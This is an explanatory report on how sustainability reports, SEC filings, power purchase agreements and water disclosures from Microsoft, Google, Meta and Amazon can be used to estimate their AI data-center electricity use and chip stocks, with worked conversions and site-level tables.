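# What Big Tech's Sustainability Reports, Capital Spending Filings and Power Contracts Reveal about AI Computing

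## What the companies publish and why people use it to count AI computing

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, and the number of those chips limits how many AI systems can run at once and how fast they work. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta own a large share of these chips, but none of them publishes a regular count. Each does publish a yearly sustainability report with its electricity use and emissions, quarterly and annual accounts for investors, and announcements of long-term electricity contracts. Outsiders use these documents to estimate *AI compute*, the stock of these chips, measured in chips or in the power they draw.

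The chips sit in data centers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) defines as facilities that house and run large computer systems. These four companies have about two-thirds of the data-center power capacity of the 15 leading companies that the financial firm Jefferies tracks, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals*. Part of that capacity serves other firms. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) divides the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers that own data centers and rent out computing, and AI software providers that need the computing, though these groups overlap considerably. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon,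 Google and others. Much of their computing is therefore included in the figures of the companies they rent from.

### Who wants a count, and why

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a study of AI agents working in groups, gives a small example of how hardware can limit experiments. On one task, a single team of 100 agents needed 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips to check its work, plus 40 of the newer H200 chips, all at the same time for 12 hours. The experimenters therefore ran single teams of 16 to 100 agents on only four tasks.

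Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* applies the same reasoning to a whole company. Epoch estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, counting other chips by their computing power relative to an H100. That is enough for about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day, and each token (the word fragment in which a model reads and writes) takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Combining this with usage statistics, Epoch estimated an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then compared that output with what a person thinks or gets done in a working day, and arrived at about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from converting chips into useful work. Epoch's interval for OpenAI's total chip stock was much narrower, from 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

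Energy planners want a count of AI computing because power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to a figure cited by the Congressional Research Service. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that this share will reach 11.8% by 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%, using data on planned shipments of computing equipment. The government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) also bases its high-demand scenario on equipment, assuming that the installed stock of AI servers grows exponentially through 2050, according to Utility Dive.

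Direct measurement of data centers has barely begun. In March EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area, where it had identified 196 companies to survey. EIA's administrator calls the pilots a necessary step toward a nationwide mandatory survey. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office, senators had pressed for such a survey, arguing that the lack of reliable, standardized data on large electricity users puts grid planning at risk.

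Investors have a more obvious interest, since the companies are spending their money. People who work on AI governance want the count as a way to enforce rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes *compute accounting*, in which a state or company declares what it used its AI chips for. An inspector adds up the declared uses and compares the sum with the total expected from the chips, estimated with instruments such as power meters. A gap points to undeclared use. Chips suit this better than datasets or algorithms because they are relatively specialised and take up a lot of physical space. Electricity for data centers also leaves a large physical footprint, but Baker and colleagues rate it as only somewhat specialised. This limits what power figures can show about AI, because a megawatt-hour used for video streaming looks the same as one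 used for AI.

They also point out a trade-off in where to put the meter. A few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data center, while measuring each chip could mean altering the design of the servers. But the electricity used by all other equipment inside the metered boundary has to be subtracted, and each subtraction adds error. A company's published electricity total has about the widest boundary possible.

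The phrase also has a narrower use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting the compute used to develop a model, so that companies cannot easily game a legal threshold. The companies' publications relate to a different quantity, the stock of chips.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and chips

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy used by equipment drawing one megawatt for one hour. Companies usually give the size of a data center in megawatts and their yearly consumption in megawatt-hours, so outsiders often have to convert between the two.

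Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory offer a convenient starting point, a server with eight chips of 400 watts each. The chips draw 3,200 watts. Cooling and losses in the power equipment come on top, and the usual measure of this overhead is *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a data center's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2 the server accounts for 3,840 watts. (Newer chips draw more than 400 watts, and a real server has other power-hungry parts, but the arithmetic is the same.)

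Now take an imaginary data center with 10,000 of these servers, hence 80,000 chips. It draws 38.4 MW. A year has 8,760 hours, so at full power all year it uses 336,384 MWh. The outsider goes backwards:

- 336,384 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 38.4 MW, the *average draw*
- 38.4 MW ÷ 1.2 = 32 MW for the computing equipment
- 32 MW ÷ 400 watts = 80,000 chips

Only the first step is pure arithmetic. The other two require a PUE and a wattage per chip, and the whole calculation assumes that the building contains only AI chips running at full power.

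It also assumes that the data center ran for the full year. If the data center had opened at midyear, it would have used about 168,000 MWh. That is an average draw of 19.2 MW over the year, which would imply 40,000 chips, half the number in the building by December. When a company is adding data centers quickly, its average draw over a year will always be lower than its draw at the end of that year.

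### One data center, from order to operation

Sustainability reports cover past electricity use, securities filings cover present spending, and power contracts cover future supply. Researchers already combine these sources. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), for example, uses securities filings and cloud companies' sustainability reports to characterise AI data-center sites. Following the imaginary data center through its construction shows why combining them helps, though in practice the order of the steps varies and some overlap.

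The money a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and land is called *capital expenditure* (capex). Capex is more useful for tracking construction than the yearly expense in the profit figure, because it includes the full price when the company pays. A $40,000 server that the company expects to use for five years adds $40,000 to capex at that point, but only $8,000 a year to expenses if the company spreads the cost evenly.

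Capital spending appears in the reports that US-listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) describes the current rules, under which a company files three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q and an annual report on Form 10-K that includes the fourth quarter. Fourth-quarter spending is the annual total minus the total for the first nine months, so a company that spent $100 in the year and $70 in the first nine months spent $30 in the fourth quarter. Google's figures are in the filings of its parent company, Alphabet. Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30 and those of the other three end on December 31, so its 10-K covers a different twelve months from theirs. Its fiscal 2026, for example, runs from July 2025 through June 2026.

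Around the same time, the company arranges electricity, often with a *power purchase agreement* (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output. Some PPAs are physical. In others, the plant sells to the grid as usual, and the two sides settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price in cash. If they agreed on $40 per MWh, the company pays the plant $10 per MWh when the market price is $30, and the plant pays the company $10 when it is $50. A press release may give the plant's size years before the data center uses any power, but that isn't the data center's size. For example, a 100 MW solar farm with a *capacity factor* of 25% (its output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year) yields 219,000 MWh a year, about two-thirds of what the imaginary 38.4 MW data center needs.

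Next, if the company constructs the building itself, the cost enters capex as the company pays its contractors. If a developer constructs it for the company to rent, it may first appear in the notes to the accounts under *leases not yet commenced*. These are signed leases for facilities the company cannot yet use, and they are not yet on its balance sheet. The chips can also appear first in the notes, as a purchase commitment, and then in capex when the company pays for them. They usually cost more than the building. But the filing doesn't show which building they went to, because the company reports its total capex as one figure or a few.

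A data center enters the sustainability report only once its chips are running. The company publishes that report the following year and includes the data center's electricity in a company-wide total. Companies commonly set the boundary of that total by *operational control*, which means a company reports the energy use of the facilities and equipment it runs, whether or not it owns them.

The same report converts the company's activity into emissions. The GHG Protocol, the usual standard for corporate emissions accounting, divides these into three scopes. Scope 1 is what the company emits itself, for instance from diesel in backup generators. The World Resources Institute's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Guidance* defines Scope 2 as emissions from the electricity, steam, heat and cooling a company buys. Scope 3 comes from suppliers and products, and includes emissions from making the chips and the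 cement in the building. One data center can therefore raise Scope 3 emissions during construction and Scope 2 emissions once its computers start using electricity.

Companies can count Scope 2 emissions in two ways. Suppose a data center uses 1,000 MWh on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. The *location-based* figure is 400 tonnes. The *market-based* figure gives credit for clean power that the company has contracted, which it proves with *energy certificates*. Each certificate is a tradable claim to one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, and a generator can sell it with the power or separately. For the same amount of computing, the market-based figure is zero if the company has 1,000 certificates, and 160 tonnes if it has 600 and the remaining power is counted at the grid average.

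### Granularity, timeliness and verifiability

Each kind of figure has to pass three tests before readers can learn much about AI compute from it. One is *granularity*, or how finely the figure is broken down, such as by region, site, type of equipment, or use. Spending figures are weak on breakdown by use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that public estimates based on dollar spending are possible but would not track in any detail how a company uses its compute, such as how much goes to research and how much to customers.

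AI chips are also hard to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) nonetheless favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for data centers, partly because about 500 existing data centers have more than 10 MW of capacity and could house parts of a cluster spread across several sites.

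*Timeliness* is how soon a figure becomes public after the period it describes. Filings are timely because they have come every quarter since 1970. In May 2026, however, the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead. If the SEC adopts the rule during 2026, companies with a December year-end could switch in early 2027 at the earliest, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Breaking the Quarterly Cycle* (2026). The rule was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

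*Verifiability* depends on who can check a figure and how thoroughly. An independent auditor gives an opinion on the financial statements in a 10-K. For a 10-Q, the accountant only reviews the statements and reports whether anything came up that would need material modification. Sustainability figures often carry *limited assurance*, an accountant's statement that a restricted review found nothing needing material correction. Like a 10-Q review, this is weaker than an audit opinion. A press release about a power contract requires no outside check, although the plant's owner or a utility regulator may publish documents that confirm parts of it.

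## Annual electricity totals and what they cover

Google, Microsoft and Meta each publish how much electricity the whole company uses in a year, but Amazon does not. The carbon and energy tables in its latest sustainability report omit this total, so outsiders have estimated it from the company's water use.

### The published totals

Google has the largest published total. Its data centers used 42,415,800 MWh in 2025, and the whole company used 43,586,600 MWh, or 43.6 terawatt-hours (TWh, millions of MWh). New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts the data centers' electricity use above Denmark's and roughly level with New Zealand's. The data centers drew about 4.8 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) on average.

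Microsoft used 37,026,353 MWh in the year to June 2025, according to its *Data Fact Sheet* (2026). That is an average draw of about 4.2 GW.

Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) records electricity use of 18,423,634 MWh in 2024, an average draw of about 2.1 GW. The company released its next report on November 19, 2026. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) and *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) both report that its electricity use rose 35% in 2025. Applying that increase to the 2024 total gives about 24.9 million MWh for 2025, an average draw of 2.8 GW. Rounding in the 35% could shift the result by about 0.1 million MWh. The error would be larger if Meta has since revised its 2024 total.

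Company-wide electricity use, in millions of MWh:

| Year | Microsoft (to June 30) | Meta (to December 31) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.77 | 7.17 |
| 2021 | 13.62 | 9.42 |
| 2022 | 18.15 | 11.51 |
| 2023 | 23.57 | 15.33 |
| 2024 | 29.83 | 18.42 |
| 2025 | 37.03 | about 24.9 (estimate) |

Over these five years Microsoft's consumption grew 3.4-fold and Meta's about 3.5-fold, or roughly 28% a year for each. Google's 2025 electricity use was roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). That is an average of about 23% a year over six years, but growth has sped up. Google's use rose 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, which implies only about 19% a year between 2019 and 2023.

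Microsoft's annual growth in electricity use, by contrast, slowed from 33% in fiscal 2022 to 24% in fiscal 2025. But the amount it adds has increased every year, from 2.9 million MWh in fiscal 2021 to 7.2 million in fiscal 2025. Its latest total also understates its size relative to Google and Meta because it ends in June 2025 and misses the second half of the year, when those companies were still building. If Microsoft kept growing at 24% a year, it used about 41 million MWh in calendar 2025, not far short of Google.

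Computing can grow considerably faster than electricity use because a newer chip usually does more work with the same power, so none of these rates measures growth in computing. For example, Amazon says in its *Sustainability Report 2025* that its Trainium3 chip delivers four times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation.

### Why Google's growth appears as 37%, 38% and 39%

Axios reports that Google's electricity use grew 37% in 2025, while S&P Global (2026) reports 38.4% and New Project Media reports 39%. The figures differ partly because S&P Global's covers Google's data centers and New Project Media's covers the whole company.

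Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. A 38.4% rise means the data centers used about 30.65 million MWh in 2024, and a 39% rise means the whole company used about 31.36 million. That leaves only 0.7 million MWh for offices and other facilities, compared with 1.17 million in 2025. Even allowing for rounding, use outside the data centers would have had to grow by at least 40%, faster than use inside them.

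The growth rates more likely differ because they start from different versions of the 2024 total. Companies revise old figures when their data or methods improve. Microsoft, for example, adjusts earlier years under a formal recalculation policy. Google's growth rate for 2025 would therefore depend on whether it was calculated from the 2024 total as first published or from a revised one.

The disagreement among the three rates hardly matters for estimates of AI compute. For the data centers, the gap between 37% and 39% changes the 2024 base by about 0.45 million MWh, or 50 MW of average draw. At any of the three rates, the average draw of Google's data centers rose by about 1.3 GW in 2025.

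### Whose electricity counts

Offices make up very little of these totals, about 2% at Meta in 2024 and under 3% at Google in 2025. Leased data centers are a bigger problem for comparing the totals. All three companies count the facilities under their operational control, but they apply that rule differently to leased buildings.

Suppose a company rents space in someone else's data center and installs servers that use 100,000 MWh a year. Cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment add another 30,000 MWh. The tenant runs the servers, but the landlord may well run the cooling, so the tenant's electricity use could be counted as either 100,000 MWh or 130,000 MWh.

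Google would count 100,000, under the rules in the schedules attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. Google's purchased electricity figure includes its owned and operated data centers, plus the electricity for its own computing equipment at leased sites. In colocation facilities, where a landlord rents data-center space to tenants, Google treats the overhead separately and reports the resulting emissions under Scope 3, category 8 ("upstream leased assets").

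Meta would now count 130,000. It used to put the overhead of leased data centers in Scope 3 as well, but according to a footnote in its index, it moved these emissions to Scope 2 in 2023 to better fit the operational control approach. The methodology pages of the same document still list this overhead under Scope 3.

The emissions figures suggest that the footnote is right. By the location-based method, which gives no credit for clean-power contracts, Meta's category 8 emissions in 2024 were 24,950 tonnes, while electricity use at its leased data centers caused 933,858 tonnes. If category 8 still included the leased sites' overhead, that overhead would be less than 3% of their other electricity use. Overhead averages 8% at Meta's own data centers, which the company regards as efficient.

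Microsoft includes leased data centers under its operational control. Its emissions table has no line for category 8, so unlike Google's, it has no separate place for leased overhead. In the example, Microsoft would presumably count 130,000 MWh if it controlled the building's operation. If it controlled only the servers, it is less clear how it would treat the other 30,000 MWh.

The totals are therefore not strictly comparable, but the discrepancy is limited. Google reported 555,000 tonnes of category 8 emissions for 2025. Its location-based Scope 2 emissions averaged about 0.35 tonnes per MWh of electricity used. At that rate, the category 8 emissions correspond to about 1.6 million MWh, which would add nearly 4% to Google's total. This rough estimate assumes that the whole category comes from overhead electricity and that the leased sites are on grids of average carbon intensity. If Google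 credited clean-power contracts against these emissions, the electricity use would be higher. Even so, the omission looks smaller than the gap of about 11% between Microsoft's fiscal 2025 total and its likely total for calendar 2025.

Under Google's rule, the leased part of its total excludes overhead, so dividing the whole total by PUE removes too much and underestimates the number of chips. For Microsoft and Meta, the opposite error is more likely. A company's published PUE may reflect its own efficient buildings, while the leased ones waste more power, so the division would remove too little and overestimate the number of chips.

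Meta's rule change may also have distorted its growth rate. The company applies such changes only from the year it makes them, so its series could have a break at 2023. Electricity use at its leased data centers nearly doubled that year, from 1,105,834 to 2,187,020 MWh. If the change applied to electricity as well as emissions, and overhead added 30% to the servers' own use, about 0.5 million MWh of the 2023 total would be overhead that the 2022 total left out. Meta's real growth in 2023 would then be 29% instead of 33%. The choice of rule matters more as leasing grows, and leased sites' share of Meta's data-center electricity rose from 11% in 2020 to 17% in 2024.

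A company's total can leave out some of the electricity used for its AI. Meta excludes the power that contractors use to build its data centers, on the grounds that it doesn't control the work, and reports the emissions in Scope 3. When a company rents computing from another cloud company, the electricity counts in the provider's total.

Electricity also differs from total energy, though the two are easy to confuse because companies report both in MWh. Google used 44,046,500 MWh of total energy in 2025, 459,900 MWh more than its electricity use. The difference is mainly fuel and purchased heating and cooling. The gap is small so far, but on-site power plants could widen it. Google's definition of total energy includes on-site electricity only when the source is renewable. Gas burned in a company's own turbines would count as fuel, and a MWh of gas yields well under a MWh of electricity. An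 outsider who looked only at purchased electricity would miss the computing those turbines powered.

Such plants are being developed, at least for Meta. Harder reports that Ohio regulators have approved a 200 MW gas plant specifically for Meta's data centers and the research firm Cleanview has identified a 521 MW gas project under construction for Meta in Utah. If another firm owns the plant and sells Meta the power, the electricity still counts as purchased and the problem doesn't arise. In 2024, Meta still got more than 99% of its electricity from the grid.

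### Filling gaps in the meter data

A company doesn't have meter readings for all the electricity used within its boundary. Google starts from invoices, monthly utility bills and meter readings. According to the schedules, where a data center, office or other building lacks these records, Google estimates its electricity use by multiplying its floor area by a rate per square foot calculated from the same year's data.

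Floor area predicts electricity use reasonably well for offices, which are much alike, but poorly for AI data centers. A hall full of AI servers can draw several times as much power as a hall of the same size with older equipment, so an average per square foot would underestimate the AI hall's use and overestimate the older one's. The total could still be about right if the estimated buildings were a typical mix, but it would be too low if they were mostly new AI sites whose billing data hadn't yet arrived.

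The risk is probably modest for large sites that Google owns, because a utility bills Google directly. Figures for leased sites are more doubtful, because the landlord may hold the meter data. Ernst & Young also gives a general warning that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results.

Meta calculates its Scope 2 emissions from what it calls activity data, such as the kilowatt-hours used at each site. Where it lacks such data for parts of its wider footprint, it uses other methods, including estimates from spending. Microsoft says its figures are the best data available when it compiles the report, and it may correct them in a later edition. It is therefore safer to calculate a growth rate with both years' figures from the newest edition than to combine two editions.

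### Estimating Amazon's electricity from its water

Amazon's report does not give the company's total electricity use. It has one table of emissions by source from 2019 to 2025 and another of renewable projects by country. Amazon does report that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy for the third year running. It calculates this percentage by adding the output of its renewable projects to the renewable power already in its local grids, then dividing by its global electricity use.

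Amazon also reports that it achieved 131,000 gigawatt-hours (131 TWh) of annual carbon-free energy production in 2025. This looks like the expected output of its finished portfolio, so it can't be used as a measure of Amazon's consumption. The portfolio has about 42 GW of capacity, including projects still in development. If all of it were running, 131 TWh a year would mean a capacity factor of 36%, which is believable for a portfolio of mostly wind and solar.

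Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*, which covers the cloud business Amazon Web Services (AWS), contains two water figures that outsiders can use to estimate the electricity use of AWS data centers. The data centers withdrew 9.4 billion liters of water in 2025 (about 2.5 billion gallons), or 0.12 liters for each kilowatt-hour (kWh, a thousandth of a MWh). Dividing the first figure by the second gives 78 billion kWh, or 78 TWh.

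Both inputs are rounded. The 0.12 could be anything from 0.115 to 0.125, and the 9.4 anything from 9.35 to 9.45, so the result could be between 75 and 82 TWh. Starting from 2.5 billion gallons gives 79 TWh, with a slightly wider range of 74 to 84 because the gallon figure is rounded more coarsely.

This estimate covers only the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, because Amazon defines the ratio as liters per kWh of "IT load". Adding the overhead, at the PUE of 1.14 that AWS reports for 2025, raises the estimate to about 89 TWh, with a range of 85 to 94. The average draw would be around 10.2 GW, including 8.9 GW for computing equipment. The estimated total is more than twice the figure for Google's data centers.

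It is unclear whether the two inputs cover the same buildings. The water total covers "leased, owned, and shared data centers", while Amazon describes the ratio only as a global figure for AWS data centers. Amazon does use different boundaries for different water figures, since its breakdown of withdrawals by local water stress covers leased and owned sites but excludes shared ones.

The estimate could be well off if the ratio also leaves out shared sites. For example, if shared sites withdrew 2 billion of the 9.4 billion liters and their cooling used more water, at 0.4 liters per kWh, they would account for 5 TWh of computing. The other sites would account for about 62 TWh, making the true total 67 TWh instead of 78. If shared sites used less water per kWh than the others, the estimate would be too low.

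Amazon's reported progress on its water goal is another reason to be cautious about the electricity estimate. The company aims to return more water to communities than its data centers use, and it puts its progress at 75%. It calculates this by adding reused water to the water its replenishment projects return, then dividing by withdrawals minus water from sustainable sources. Replenishment projects returned 9.4 billion liters in 2025, which happens to equal the published withdrawals, so progress should be at least 100%. Some of the replenished water may count only toward Amazon's separate goal for its operations in India. Or Amazon may calculate progress from a larger withdrawal total than the one it published. If it does, and the 0.12 ratio also covers that larger total, the electricity estimate is too low.

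An Amazon total of 89 TWh seems plausible in size. Data centers worldwide used at least 485 TWh in 2025, according to Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, which calls AWS the market leader. Amazon's share would be up to 18%, while the latest company-wide totals for Google, Microsoft and Meta together come to about 22%. Amazon also says it added more data-center capacity in 2025 than any other company, including more than 1.2 GW in the fourth quarter. These comparisons support the idea that Amazon uses the most electricity of the four, but they are too rough to show whether it used 75 TWh or 95 TWh.

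A better figure may come from a target that Amazon announced in November 2026. *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030* (Hurst, 2026) reports that the company wants to cut emissions per MWh of electricity by 65% from the 2019 level. According to *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026), Amazon already tracks this measure internally but hasn't disclosed the 2019 baseline. It plans to report the measure every year and is still working out exactly what to disclose.

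If Amazon publishes the measure as an actual number of tonnes per MWh, outsiders could estimate its electricity use by dividing its Scope 2 emissions, which were 3.74 million tonnes in 2025, by that number. A hypothetical intensity of 0.05 tonnes per MWh would mean 74.8 million MWh, provided that both figures count emissions the same way. A percentage change since 2019 would not be enough for this calculation. The total would also cover all of Amazon's operations, so outsiders would still have to subtract other uses, such as warehouses, grocery stores and chargers for more than 50,000 electric delivery vans, to find the data centers' share.

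## Breakdowns by region and by site

A company-wide total does not show where the computing is. The four companies differ widely in how finely they break down their electricity use. Meta gives the most detail, reporting each data center it owns separately. Microsoft published electricity use by metropolitan area for the first time in July 2026. Google reports electricity use only for four world regions, though it lists water use by site. Amazon publishes no electricity figures, but its water figures for some states allow a rough estimate.

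Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports a similar ranking by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao, who put Meta first for environmental transparency, Google and Microsoft roughly level in second place, and Amazon last. His ranking covers many kinds of disclosure, but with its new table, Microsoft discloses much more than Google about where its computing is located.

Figures for world regions show little more than broad trends. North America accounted for 74% of Google's electricity use in 2025 and 56% of Microsoft's in fiscal 2025. Growth in Microsoft's electricity use rose from 20.5% in fiscal 2024 to 25.9% in fiscal 2025 in North America, while it slowed from 44.4% to 20.6% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

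### Microsoft's metropolitan areas

The table in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists 29 locations, which together used 15.9 TWh in fiscal 2025. That is 43% of the company's total, mainly because the table covers only data centers that Microsoft owns and operates. It also leaves out electricity used in commissioning, when engineers test a new building's equipment before it enters service. Finally, it omits the smallest locations, which together account for less than 1% of the electricity used by owned data centers, or at most about 0.16 TWh.

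Microsoft gives no location for the other 21.1 TWh. If its offices use about 3% of the company's electricity, as Google's do, they account for 1.1 TWh. That leaves about 20 TWh, an average draw of 2.3 GW. Leased data centers presumably use most of it.

The table is also much more complete for some regions than for others. Its locations account for 56% of Microsoft's electricity in North America, 36% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 13% in Asia and no more than 1% in Latin America. A low figure for a city is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft has little computing there. The table lists 7,704 MWh for Sydney, an average draw of less than 1 MW, but Microsoft may also lease data centers there. A low figure can also mean that a site had barely opened, as may be true of Atlanta at 1.3 MW.

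Three of the larger locations have these average draws:

- Boydton, Virginia: 355 MW (3,113,847 MWh)
- Des Moines, Iowa: 246 MW (2,152,335 MWh)
- Dublin, Ireland: 149 MW (1,308,581 MWh)

Each of these locations may include more than one campus, because Microsoft defines a location as a metropolitan area, which can be a city or a "regional cluster". The Des Moines figure could come from one campus drawing 246 MW or from five drawing about 49 MW each. Readers also couldn't tell from the total whether one of the five was new and full of AI chips while the others ran ordinary cloud services.

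Clusters also vary in size. Microsoft combines the Swedish towns of Gävle and Sandviken but lists Ashburn and Manassas, both in Northern Virginia, separately. Anyone comparing the table with building permits or satellite images would first have to find all the data centers Microsoft owns in an area.

Some of the figures are estimates, because Microsoft extrapolates electricity use from a site's capacity in megawatts when it lacks primary data. An outsider who calculated such a site's capacity from its electricity use would partly be recovering Microsoft's own assumption. Deloitte & Touche reviewed other parts of the fact sheet but not this table.

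### Meta's data centers over five years

Meta's 18 named data centers used 81% of its electricity in 2024. Meta reports most of the rest as a single total for leased data centers, without giving their locations. It lists each data center it owns separately once the site is online, however little electricity it uses. It groups warehouses, network equipment and colocation sites together if they use less than 100,000 MWh a year.

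Because the series goes back to 2020, it shows how quickly sites expand. These are some of the lines converted to average draw, in megawatts:

| Site | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle Mountain, Utah | – | 26 | 58 | 90 | 127 |
| Huntsville, Alabama | – | 10 | 42 | 70 | 99 |
| Gallatin, Tennessee | – | 0 | 1 | 13 | 41 |
| Prineville, Oregon | 78 | 103 | 112 | 157 | 197 |
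| New Albany, Ohio | 31 | 58 | 80 | 91 | 60 |
| All leased sites | 91 | 110 | 126 | 250 | 350 |

Eagle Mountain and Huntsville each took about four years to reach roughly 100 MW, growing by around 30 MW a year. Prineville was already a large site in 2020 and still added 85 MW between 2022 and 2024. Outsiders who looked only for new locations would miss this growth at existing sites.

Electricity use at Meta's New Albany site fell by 34% in 2024. Meta gives no reason. The company may have removed old servers or emptied buildings to refit them, or it may have reported some buildings under another line. Because newer chips are more efficient, the fall doesn't prove that the site lost computing power.

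Some of Meta's AI campuses are so large that they should be easy to pick out once they are running. According to Energy Central's *Meta AI Buildout Needs 2 GW of New Gas-Fired Electricity*, Mark Zuckerberg confirmed in July 2025 that the Prometheus campus in Ohio would exceed 1 GW when it opened in 2026. A steady 1 GW would use 8.76 TWh a year, which is almost half of Meta's entire consumption in 2024 and nearly 17 times the figure for New Albany, the only Ohio site that Meta lists.

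Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will be even bigger. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes it as Meta's largest AI training cluster and says it is planned to have 5 GW of computing equipment. Running at full power all year, that equipment would use 43.8 TWh of electricity, slightly more than all of Google used in 2025. The series through 2024 does not list Louisiana.

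Even a campus this large could be hard to identify if Meta rented it from another company, because its electricity would probably be included in the line for leased sites. Readers would see an enormous increase in that line but would need other evidence to locate the campus. A site's electricity total also doesn't separate AI training from the rest of Meta's computing, so the label "AI campus" has to come from the company's announcements.

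### Water as a stand-in for electricity at Google

The schedules attached to Ernst & Young's review list water use for 40 named Google data-center locations in 2025. Council Bluffs, Iowa, withdrew the most, 1,746 million gallons, or 13% of the data-center total. Its share of electricity may differ, but 13% of Google's data-center electricity would be about 5.5 TWh, an average draw of roughly 620 MW.

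Microsoft's table can be used to test this method because it lists both water and electricity for each location. Across the table, Microsoft withdrew an average of 0.30 liters of water per kWh. An outsider who knew only the water figures and this average would estimate Dublin's power draw at 7 MW, but it was 149 MW. The estimate for Phoenix would be 378 MW, but the actual figure was 109 MW. Phoenix used about 75 times as much water per kWh as Dublin. Microsoft also estimates some missing water readings from electricity use and cooling technology, which should make the method look more accurate than it is.

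Correcting for climate wouldn't make companies' water use comparable, because they cool their data centers differently even in the same place. Microsoft withdrew 981 million liters of water in Phoenix in fiscal 2025, while AWS's facilities there use no water-based cooling, according to WaterWorld's *AWS adds water withdrawal reporting to sustainability dashboard*. Using less water can also increase electricity use. Amazon says the chillers that some companies use instead of evaporating water typically need 25% to 35% more.

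Meta's data suggest that water use is an unreliable indicator of growth even at a single site, where the cooling might stay the same. At Clonee in Ireland, electricity use rose by 70% between 2021 and 2024 while water withdrawals fell by 38%. At New Albany, withdrawals rose by 19% in a year when electricity use fell by 34%. Harder reports that direct water consumption across the whole company fell by 4% in 2025, despite the 35% rise in electricity use.

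Google's total water consumption and electricity use grew at more similar rates in 2025. Water consumption rose by 34%, Axios reports, and electricity use by 37%. But these totals are of little use for judging individual sites, because differences in cooling can cancel out when sites are added together.

Google's water figures cover data centers it owns or fully leases, while its electricity total also includes its equipment in shared data centers. The water figures exclude seawater, so a coastal site that used it for cooling could appear to use very little water.

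At some sites the water may have nothing to do with cooling. Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, withdrew 66.7 million gallons and discharged 60.0 million, almost exactly 90%. Where Google has no discharge meter, it assumes that 90% of domestic water, such as water from sinks and toilets, is discharged. If the Storey County figure comes from that assumption, readers can learn almost nothing from it about the computers there. Council Bluffs discharged only 23%, which fits a site that evaporates most of its water for cooling.

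### Estimating Amazon's electricity by state

The calculation is more reliable for Amazon, because it publishes liters of water per kWh for several cloud regions. AWS's *Virginia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives water withdrawals of 996 million liters in 2025 and a rate of 0.06 liters per kWh. If the state rates, like the global rate, count only the electricity that reaches computing equipment, that equipment used about 16.6 TWh in Virginia. Multiplying by the local PUE of 1.15 gives about 19 TWh for the data centers as a whole.

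The *Oregon Sustainability Fact Sheet*, *Ohio Sustainability Fact Sheet* and *California Sustainability Fact Sheet*, also from 2026, have the figures for the same calculation:

| State | Water withdrawn (million liters) | Liters per kWh | PUE | Estimated electricity (TWh) | Average draw (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 996 | 0.06 | 1.15 | 17.6–20.8 | 2.0–2.4 |
| Oregon | 914 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 8.2–8.9 | 0.9–1.0 |
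| Ohio | 354 | 0.06 | 1.12 | 6.1–7.2 | 0.7–0.8 |
| California | 154 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.05 |

The ranges account only for rounding in the liters-per-kWh rates, which matters most for Virginia and Ohio because their rates are so low. As with the global estimate, the two water figures may also cover different buildings, because AWS gives the rate for data centers it operates but withdrawals for the whole state.

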